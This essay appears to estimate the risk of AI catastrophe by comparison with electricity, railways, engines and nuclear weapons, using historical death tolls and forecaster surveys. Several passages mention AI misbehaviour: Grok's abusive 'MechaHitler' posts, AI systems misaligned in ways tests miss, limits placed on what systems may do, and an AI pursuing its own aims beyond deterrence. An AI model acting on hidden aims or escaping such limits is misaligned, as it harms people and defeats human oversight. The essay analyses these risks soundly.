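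In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. They also wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who accepts this should allow for two quite different futures, rather than treat the one in which AI is a normal technology as an average with small errors around it.

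### Separate failures and single attacks

The premise that AI systems fail separately matters more than it may seem. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance per year of failing badly. About 10 systems will fail in a typical year, and it would be very rare for more than 25 to fail. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere because of a flaw. The average is still 10 failures a year, but in about one year out of a hundred, the AI fails at every hospital at once.

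Something similar has happened on a small scale. In 2025 a single update to Grok, a chatbot that millions of people used on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. X noticed and took Grok down the same day, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it soon returned and people went on trusting its answers.

Deliberate attacks are a greater problem for the argument from slow diffusion, because a catastrophe may need only one deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted part of this point in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They wrote that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on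 how well society prepares, so they favour resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer computer security as evidence that defenders can keep up. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. But the change was not smooth, and at one time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

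A shopping site can come back online after an attack, but a new pathogen might kill a large part of humanity before defenders catch up, so even a temporary advantage for attackers could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that a biological attacker still needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to get. That is a good reason to think such an attack would be difficult, but it doesn't depend on how slowly electricity spread.

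### Tools that act

Thompson lists problems that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as normal for a new technology: financial bubbles and monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period before regulation, and contests between offence and defence. He accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI also differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can increasingly decide for itself what to do, while they gave people better tools. If so, the record of those technologies has the same gap as the nuclear record, because neither includes a technology that pursued its own aims.

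Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment, for example by limiting what a system may do. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that this did not seem particularly hard. Companies would still have to apply the limits, even when a less restricted system is more useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also had to take account of AI systems that can work more independently of people. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for describing an instruction many thousands of lines long as a single prompt, and for not releasing the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

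They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. A forecaster should be ready to revise such an estimate quickly, but she can't treat the risk as zero in the meantime. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%, her estimate should be 2%.

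### Common ground with AI 2027

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, jointly with the *AI 2027* team. Much of their agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply, and can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people.

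Both sides agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that "things would not be normal at all" if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this unlikely, because they think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not, and three of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

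This concession limits how far a forecaster can rely on the comparison with electricity. If she thinks strong AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within the decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor would not want her to apply the normal-technology view to the cases where it does, so she has to estimate the danger in those cases some other way.

The two groups also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They advised people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not to give any one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether controls would still work on systems much more capable than people.

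Some of their shared expectations have not lasted. They thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. By mid-2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted the evidence that AI agents could work alone for long periods. These developments should reduce confidence in predictions that strong AGI is far away, though they don't show that it is close.

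According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025–26 would significantly change his assessment.

### General-purpose does not mean ordinary in danger

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three of the economists' criteria. *AI 2027* agrees that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

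Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, it doesn't follow that its dangers are ordinary. None of the three criteria concerns harm, so a technology could meet them all and still be capable of causing a catastrophe. Earlier general-purpose technologies also made possible some very large military and environmental disasters. Slow adoption doesn't show that AI's dangers are ordinary either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that the pace of adoption reflects the institutions that adopt a technology, and may reveal little about the technology itself.

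Wide use can even increase the tail risk. Suppose a billion people use a technology, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. Almost everyone would find it safe, but the total risk would be about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. If only a thousand people could use it, the annual risk would be a million times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly avoid inferring safety from generality alone. They wrote in their guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. They also denied sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their account of how technology affects society is closer to an inside view than to a base rate. The comparison to electricity supports their argument that economic change will be slow, but the low estimate of tail risk depends much more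 on whether people can control AI systems and defend against their misuse.

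## Have general-purpose technologies been free of catastrophe?

No general-purpose technology has killed 10% of humanity within five years, so none has caused a catastrophe by the threshold that forecasters use for AI. But several have helped people kill each other in war. Armies fought the two world wars with railways, engines and mass-produced weapons, and *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes a range of 57 to 82 million deaths for the two wars together. That is the equivalent of roughly 2.5% to 3.6% of the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1940. The comparison with electricity is less reassuring if such deaths are counted in the record of general-purpose technologies.

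### How electricity changed war

Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the kind of broad, gradual effect that electricity had on armed forces and the industries that supplied them. They treat nuclear fission as narrow because its military use is mainly in nuclear weapons, even though those weapons affected strategy in unpredictable ways.

They traced electricity's military history mainly from the mid-1800s to 1918, using trade journals, archives and the writings of officers who introduced electrical equipment. In the 1880s and 1890s, writers predicted rays of destruction and engines that would give the enemy electric shocks. In 1911, a magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. None of this happened. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, firing ships' guns and, above all, sending messages. British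 radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War, and some observers thought this did more than anything else to defeat them.

Electric motors also made mass production possible, and American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Allied planners ranked Germany's electricity supply among their most important bombing targets because so many industries depended on it.

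To measure the delays, Ding and Dafoe dated the spread of particular innovations.

| Innovation | Entered service | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | British navy, 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | German air force, 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |

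Submarines, a narrower technology than electricity, spread quickly in the same period. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. The British navy took almost exactly as long to adopt radio, so not every use of electricity spread slowly. But electric firing took about forty years to reach half of the British battle fleet, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Important new uses of electricity also kept appearing, such as radar in the 1940s.

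Ding and Dafoe also find that electricity helped some armed forces much more than others. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from Russian radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia did better with submarines, which needed a small group of specialists, than with electrification, which needed a whole industry. On this view, a general-purpose technology gives the greatest military advantage to countries that already have a strong civilian industry in it.

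They infer from this history that AI will transform armed forces later than most commentators expect. The current wave of AI began with advances in deep learning in the early 2010s, so if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects will not arrive until around the 2050s. They expect those effects to be greatest in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and smaller in autonomous weapons. The 2050s date is a weak prediction, however. They offer this as an initial guide based on one case, acknowledge that some AI systems are autonomous in a way that electricity is not, and cite evidence that new general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to.

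Ding and Dafoe date the completion of electricity's military transformation to the Second World War, the deadliest war in history. For tail risk, the death toll matters more than the date. Governments had about sixty years to see that industry was making war more destructive, and they still did not prevent the war. Slow diffusion gives people time to respond to a danger but doesn't guarantee that they will.

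### Railways, nitrogen and the world wars

Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies by wagon or take food from the farms it passed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways let governments move and feed such armies, and the telegraph let generals command them.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tested how much this mattered, using figures for thirteen great powers in the years each was at war between 1600 and 2000. From 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways, the average great power at war had about 2 million more men under arms than before. The share of its population in the armed forces was also about 2 percentage points higher, a large increase given that the eighteenth-century average was 1.6%. Both figures fell after 1970, around the time that cruise missiles and other precise weapons made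 mass armies less useful.

Many other things changed after 1859, so the date alone doesn't prove that railways were responsible. Onorato and his co-authors therefore also compared countries by the length of their track, and found that those with more track mobilized more people, even after accounting for population, income and type of government. Causation could also run the other way, if governments that wanted large armies built railways to carry them. But data from the economist Dan Bogart suggest that governments expecting a war usually took control of existing railways rather than building more track.

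Armies of this size needed explosives made from nitrogen compounds. Germany imported its nitrates from Chile until the British navy cut off the supply in 1914. The chemist Fritz Haber had already found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch had turned the method into an industrial process. By spring 1917 two giant plants were producing enough nitrate for Germany to keep fighting, according to *American Scientist*.

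Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, link Haber's process to 100 to 150 million deaths in armed conflicts during the twentieth century, a figure they take from an online historical atlas by Matthew White. They attribute these deaths to the process because it became the basis of the world's ammunition supply. This attribution is very broad, since many of those people died of hunger, disease or massacre, and some would have died in the same wars even if their explosives had been made with Chilean nitrate instead. The range is closer to a rough count of deaths in the industrial era's wars than to an estimate of the additional deaths caused by Haber's process.

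### Coal, steam and the climate

Steam engines led to mass death more slowly, by warming the climate. They made it profitable to burn coal on a huge scale, and later engines did the same for oil. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming builds up long after the user has had the benefit. Inspecting each engine for safety would not have revealed this danger.

Estimates of the resulting deaths are much less certain than counts of war dead. *Why is the world not yet ready to use alternative fuel vehicles?* cites a World Health Organization projection that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year, from malnutrition and other causes. At that rate, it would kill 25 million people in a century. But the real number depends on future emissions, how well poor countries can adapt, and whether the climate changes more abruptly than expected.

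Dirty air already kills far more people than that. The same article gives the organization's estimate of 4.2 million deaths from outdoor air pollution in 2016. (General-purpose technologies are not responsible for all of them, since farming and natural dust also pollute the air.)

Neither kind of harm comes close to the threshold for a catastrophe, which is 10% of humanity, or about 820 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Over five years, climate change is projected to kill 1.25 million people, and outdoor air pollution would kill about 21 million at the 2016 rate. Climate change could still cause a catastrophe indirectly, for instance if a drought helped start a war between nuclear powers, but a forecaster would then have to decide whether to attribute the deaths to the steam engine, the drought or the nuclear weapons.

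### One technology under three rules

Motor vehicles show how much a technology's death toll depends on which deaths we attribute to it. Economists could argue about whether the internal combustion engine is general-purpose, but it powers farms, ships, factories and armies as well as cars, and researchers have counted the deaths unusually thoroughly. A forecaster could count only deaths from accidents while operating the technology, or deaths in wars fought with it, or deaths from its long-run side effects.

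| Rule | What it includes | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | All road crashes up to 2022 | 54–69 |
| Wars | Every death in the two world wars | 57–82 |
| Side effects | Air pollution and lead from vehicles | 7–15 |
| All three | | 118–166 |

The figures for crashes and side effects come from Miner and colleagues, who add them to reach a total of about 60 to 80 million deaths. They mention the world wars only for scale and don't blame vehicles for them. The war row is therefore an upper limit for those two wars, and it is surely much too high for vehicles alone, since armies in the First World War still relied mostly on trains and horses. The side-effects row is too low because Miner and colleagues did not estimate deaths from climate change, noise or lack of exercise.

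Adding the other two rows to the accidents roughly doubles the total. The choice of rule affects the tail much more. Crashes and the world wars killed similar numbers of people, but the crashes were spread over more than a century and the wars over about ten years. Road crashes now kill about 1.3 million people a year, or 0.08% of humanity every five years. The world wars killed between 1% and 2% of humanity for every five years of fighting. A forecaster who counts only accidents will therefore find a high but steady toll and miss the technology's contribution to two of the worst events in history.

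People also learn from accidents more easily than from wars. American road deaths fell from 150 per billion kilometres in 1921 to 9.4 in 2002, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. Engineers and governments had millions of crashes to study. They also faced no enemy trying to defeat each new seat belt or speed limit, whereas each side in a war tries to defeat whatever protects the other.

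Which deaths to count against AI depends on the question. Counting accidents is enough to estimate how many people self-driving cars will kill. An estimate of catastrophic risk should include deliberate killing, because a war or an attack using AI is one of the main ways 820 million people might die. It should also include accidents that could spread across the world, and side effects that could become that deadly within five years. Most importantly, the same rule should apply to AI and to earlier technologies. If we count only electrocutions against electricity but count engineered pandemics and wars against AI, AI will look worse partly because we counted differently.

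She also has to decide whether to count all the deaths in a war or only the additional deaths due to the technology. Suppose a future war fought with AI kills 900 million people, and the same war without AI would have killed 500 million. The war is a catastrophe, but AI is responsible for only 400 million extra deaths, which is below the threshold. For a forecast of catastrophes caused by AI, the better question is whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI. Here the answer is no, because 500 million deaths would also have fallen short of the threshold. (The figures are invented.)

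A broader question can bring forecasters closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI and sceptics differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. When asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of this narrowing may come from the longer period rather than the wider definition.

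### Politics and population growth

One objection is that governments, not engines and ammonia, started the world wars, for reasons such as territory, alliances and ideology. Mass killing is also much older than industry. The Taiping rebellion in China (1850–64) killed perhaps 20 million people or more, out of about 1.2 billion then alive. That share of humanity is similar to the toll of a world war, though over a longer period, and most of the fighting involved little industrial technology.

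This objection is partly right. It shows that a count of war deaths overstates what technology added, and nobody can say precisely by how much. But politics and technology are not rivals for a fixed number of deaths. Suppose that a war kills 70 million people, that it would have killed 20 million without modern industry, and that it would not have happened at all under wiser leaders. Industry accounts for 50 million of the deaths and bad leadership accounts for all 70 million, and both statements are true. (These numbers are invented too.)

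Onorato and colleagues found some evidence that nationalism and railways reinforced each other's effect on the size of armies. Many historians think nationalism made mass armies possible, beginning with the French Revolution in 1789, but the researchers found no general increase in army size after that date. They then used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that schools teach national loyalty. Higher literacy went with greater mobilization in countries that also had extensive railways. This may be because patriotism made people willing to fight, while governments still needed trains to supply them.

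Politics will also affect how people use AI. A forecaster who excluded every past death with a political cause would be estimating the danger of a technology in a world without rivalry or hatred. She should count those deaths unless she has reason to think future politics will be safer.

Larger populations, including those of new great powers such as the United States, explain more of the increase in army size than mobilization does. The average force of a great power at war grew about fifteenfold between the eighteenth century and the twentieth, from 180,000 to 2.8 million, while the share of the population in uniform only doubled. Population growth matters for the number of deaths, but much less for a threshold defined as a share of humanity.

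Population growth was itself partly a result of technology. Erisman et al. estimate that fertilizer from Haber's process fed 48% of the world's people in 2008. But most of the growth in fertilizer use came after 1945, so this does little to answer the objection as it applies to the world wars. The billions of people the process has kept alive count in judging whether the technology was worth having, but they do not reduce the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

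The evidence from before 1945 only moderately supports the idea that general-purpose technologies make the worst outcomes worse. These technologies made very large wars easier to fight, but older methods had already killed comparable shares of humanity. Nuclear weapons support the idea much more strongly.

### The bomb as one application

Nuclear weapons, which this comparison usually contrasts with electricity, were one application of physics and heavy industry. The Manhattan Project enriched its uranium in Tennessee partly because the region had plenty of electric power. Fission is also used in power stations, and reactors make radioactive materials that doctors use to find and treat cancer.

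The two comparisons may therefore apply at different levels, since nuclear weapons are a terrible application of technologies that industry made possible. AI would then correspond to industry, and an AI-designed pathogen or a fully automated army would correspond to the bomb. Amodei makes both comparisons in the same sentence, likening AI to nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and to the Industrial Revolution.

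The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an argument of this kind in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He wrote it after the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Patel replied that AI, with its thousands of uses across the economy, is closer to industrialization than to "some self-contained pure weapon." He argued that Thompson's logic would have entitled governments to seize any factory during the Industrial Revolution.

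Patel acknowledged that industrialization led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. He said free societies responded by banning or regulating particular destructive uses while leaving the rest of industry in private hands, and he wanted the same approach to AI. If only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, he would not want that company to be private, but he expected many competitors.

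This argument is about who should control AI, and it includes no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. If anything, it makes the Industrial Revolution a less reassuring precedent, because it counts nuclear weapons among the products of industrialization. The history of the bans is not very reassuring either. In 1925, most states agreed not to use chemical weapons, after armies had used them throughout the First World War. No agreement stopped the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and the norm against using nuclear weapons emerged only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Societies did adapt, but usually after a weapon had killed many people, and adapting that late is possible only if enough people and institutions survive the first use to make the rules.

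The distinction between an application and the technology beneath it may also not hold for AI. A steam engine cannot design a bomb, and people had to do much more work to turn fission into a weapon. A sufficiently capable AI system might do that kind of work itself, or be dangerous because of its own aims. Banning particular uses would then be less effective, because the general system itself would be dangerous.

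If industry made the bomb possible, any catastrophe the bomb causes is also a catastrophe of industrial technology, and the tail risk of the industrial age is at least as great as the risk of nuclear war. A forecaster therefore cannot treat industry's record as mild by putting the bomb in a separate class.

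## What probability of catastrophe does the nuclear record give?

Reasonable methods put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 between about 4% and nearly 50%. Most of that spread comes from what people assume before they look at the historical record, because the record is short and contains almost no relevant events.

The nuclear record contains two wartime uses, both in August 1945. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, give ranges of 70,000 to 140,000 deaths for Hiroshima and 40,000 to 70,000 for Nagasaki. The combined toll was less than 0.01% of the world's population at the time, and a catastrophe would have required more than a thousand times as many deaths. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so there have been no nuclear catastrophes in 81 years.

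### An upper limit from a quiet record

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of going 81 years without one is (1 − *p*) to the 81st power. When *p* is 1%, that is 44%, so a record with no catastrophe would be unsurprising. When *p* is 10%, it is about 0.02%, so we can more or less rule out that rate.

Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate that would have left only a 5% chance of seeing no events. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of trials, which here gives 3/81, or about 3.7% a year (the exact figure is 3.6%).

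This is a very loose upper limit. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 would be about 94%. Eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe are therefore consistent with a risk this century anywhere from practically zero to near certainty.

### Turning zero into a rate

To get an estimate rather than a limit, a forecaster needs a prior. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to assume as little as possible. Here, using it is equivalent to adding one imaginary year containing half a catastrophe to the real record of 81 years without one. The result is half a catastrophe in 82 years, or about 0.6% a year.

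The 0.6% figure is an average of many rates that might be true, so each further year without a catastrophe should lower the forecaster's estimate a little. She would give 0.5/82 for 2027, then 0.5/83 for 2028 if 2027 passed without one, and so on down to 0.5/155 for 2100. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each year gives 72%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe by the end of 2100 is about 28%. Applying 0.6% to each of the 74 years would give 36%, because that method treats the rate as known.

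A simpler case shows why the answer falls. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 1.2% a year, which also averages 0.6%. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is zero in the first case and about 59% in the second, so the overall chance is about 30%, well below 36%. When the rate is high, a catastrophe often happens early, and later ones don't raise the chance of at least one.

Other priors give very different answers. A uniform prior, which treats every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, amounts to starting with one catastrophe in two imaginary years. A sceptic might instead start with one in a thousand.

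| Prior | Average yearly rate before the record | Average yearly rate after 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1.2% | 47% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.09% | 6% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the difference between 47% and 6% comes entirely from the prior. None of the three priors is neutral. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both start from an average of 50% a year, which hardly anyone would have believed even in 1945. The sceptical prior is more realistic, but the 81 years of evidence barely change its estimate, lowering the chance by 2100 from 7% to 6%.

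The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The few bombs that existed in 1946 could not have killed a tenth of humanity, so the earliest years hardly count as trials. Dropping the first twenty years raises the Jeffreys estimate from 0.6% to 0.8% a year. The rate may also change in the future. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) sees a growing willingness among states to sidestep the norms that have restrained them, and notes that the war in Ukraine has led some to reconsider getting their own nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis.

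### What forecasters predicted in 2022

People who forecast nuclear risk, professionally or as a hobby, mostly give lower probabilities than the Jeffreys prior does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts for estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. These were their median estimates after they had debated the questions.

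| Outcome caused by nuclear weapons | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

Williams and colleagues convert the catastrophe forecasts for 2100 into yearly rates of about 0.05% for the superforecasters and 0.11% for the experts. The historical record can't show which group is right, because 81 years without a catastrophe would be likely at either rate. The probability is 96% at a yearly rate of 0.05% and 91% at 0.11%. Even at the Jeffreys estimate of 0.6%, it is about 61%.

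The expert figures also depend on only 13 answers. The median is the seventh highest, and one or two different recruits could have moved it. A more basic problem is that researchers don't know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

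The participants disagreed about the base rate. Most said it was zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years (1.3% or 2.6% a year), depending on whether the two bombings counted separately. Those rates, however, are for a much less destructive event. Still others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which brought the count back to zero. One team said such choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Those who settled on zero did not agree on how to turn it into a probability, though some used the rule of three.

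The forecasts were low partly because killing 10% of humanity is hard. Many participants thought it would take either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some ruled out terrorists, who they thought could never obtain hundreds of warheads. The superforecasters who answered a separate question gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. That is eight times the figure that superforecasters as a group gave for a catastrophe by the same date, so they seem to have expected most nuclear attacks to fall far short of a catastrophe.

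### How near were the near misses?

Even with no nuclear catastrophe on record, the danger might have been high if the world often came close to nuclear war. Some tournament participants tried to estimate that danger by listing near misses and giving each a probability of ending in war. The method is sensible, but there is no agreement on which incidents to count. Williams and colleagues collected six such lists. The longest, from the Future of Life Institute, has 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016. The shortest, by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, has three between 1945 and 2017, because he counted only cases in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

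Suppose each near miss had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The longest list would then imply a rate of about 0.4% a year and the shortest about 0.04%. If the chance were 10%, the rates would be ten times higher. Both percentages are invented, and real ones would surely vary from case to case. A forecaster can therefore get a rate anywhere between 0.04% and 4% a year from the same history, which is a wider range than the three priors gave.

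The risk estimate depends more on the most dangerous incident than on the number of incidents. Bunn (2026) recalls in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that President Kennedy guessed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, and if a quarter of such wars would have killed a tenth of humanity, then that crisis alone carried about an 8% risk of a catastrophe on that scale. Spread over 81 years, this is 0.1% a year, roughly the nuclear experts' rate for all causes combined. But Kennedy was only guessing, and the peaceful outcome neither confirms nor refutes his figure.

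Later estimates have the same weakness. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance in autumn 2022 that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Ukrainians never encircled them, so the estimate was never tested.

It is also unclear whether a near miss should raise or lower an estimate. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. One forecaster might conclude that civilization once depended on one man's judgment, and another that the system left room for judgment and worked. Some near misses may still be secret, which would make every list of them incomplete.

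### Nuclear winter and the gap between catastrophe and extinction

The two tournament groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and about seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

Nuclear winter matters so much because bombs alone would leave most countries untouched. Whether billions of people elsewhere would starve depends on how much soot the burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere and how long it would stay there. Scientists can study volcanic eruptions, but the participants questioned how closely their effects resemble those of burning cities. The results also depend on the number, type, location and season of the explosions that a modeller assumes. Some participants believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter,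 while others doubted that even a global war would. A few were suspicious of the research because many of the scientists had campaigned for arms control, though they admitted that the scientists might have started campaigning because their results were frightening.

Extinction is much less likely than catastrophe even if the pessimists are right about the climate. A war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic would be unlikely targets. Dividing one median by the other suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and one in 15 according to the experts. (This is a rough guide, since a ratio of medians need not match any one person's view.)

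Earlier estimates of extinction risk over roughly a century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, although they define the worst outcome slightly differently. The highest is about 300 times the lowest, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.074% as a measurement accurate to two digits.

### Newer forecasts have not settled the matter

In 2024 Williams and colleagues surveyed 41 superforecasters and 110 nuclear experts, many more specialists than the tournament had. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5% among experts and from 0.15% to 2.3% among superforecasters.

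These figures look similar to the earlier ones but concern a far smaller disaster. Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of humanity, roughly one eightieth of the threshold for a catastrophe. The superforecasters' 1% by 2045 is about 0.05% a year, the same rate that the tournament's superforecasters gave for a catastrophe. The two estimates are consistent only if nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 820 million. More probably, the two groups had different opinions, or people's answers don't vary enough with the size of the disaster they are asked about.

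The same survey gives another reason to doubt a constant yearly rate. The median expert saw a 5% chance that a conflict between Russia and the United States would kill at least 500 people by 2030, and would roughly triple their estimate of nuclear catastrophe if that happened. On that view, the risk is concentrated in a few bad years, and a long run of calm years is weak evidence of how the world would fare in the next crisis.

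Forecasters disagree even more when they work through a crisis step by step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered invented crises that began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation at each of five steps, the last being a nuclear attack on an American state. In one scenario involving China, their estimates for the last step differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened every second, all-out nuclear war would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

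Much of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets one in 10 billion. Any forecast of AI catastrophe that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of conditions can vary in the same way. Knowledge of the subject didn't help either, since nuclear experts and general forecasters at the workshops showed no consistent difference in their estimates.

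More recent publications have added little new evidence. In October 2026 a commission convened by *The Lancet* named two threats with a "non-zero" risk of causing extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. Anderson (2026) writes in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission had no historical record to model, so it took its figures from the 2022 tournament. Treating the commission's report as independent support for the tournament would therefore count the same answers twice.

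### Would the causes of restraint work for AI?

A forecaster who uses nuclear weapons as the reference class would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at a few percent, perhaps considerably more, and the probability of extinction at well under 1%. Before using these figures as a starting point for AI, she needs to know why there has been no nuclear war since 1945, because the figures already include the effect of whatever has prevented one.

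The more optimistic forecasters usually give deterrence, the fear of retaliation, as the explanation. Deterrence could also work in open conflict between states armed with AI, but it requires an attacker that the victim can identify and that wants to survive. The victim may be unable to identify someone who anonymously releases a pathogen designed with AI, and an AI system pursuing its own aims may be neither identifiable nor concerned with survival. The other side must also know about the threat in advance. The Carnegie Endowment considers 1945 a doubtful guide to the present because Japan didn't know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not make it surrender. For the same reason, a state could not deter others with a decisive AI system that it had kept secret.

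Suppose that nuclear weapons carry a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe with deterrence and would carry 0.4% without it. If AI is otherwise equally dangerous, but deterrence works against only half of the danger, its yearly risk would be 0.25%. By 2100 that adds up to about 17%, compared with 7% for nuclear weapons. (All of these rates are invented.)

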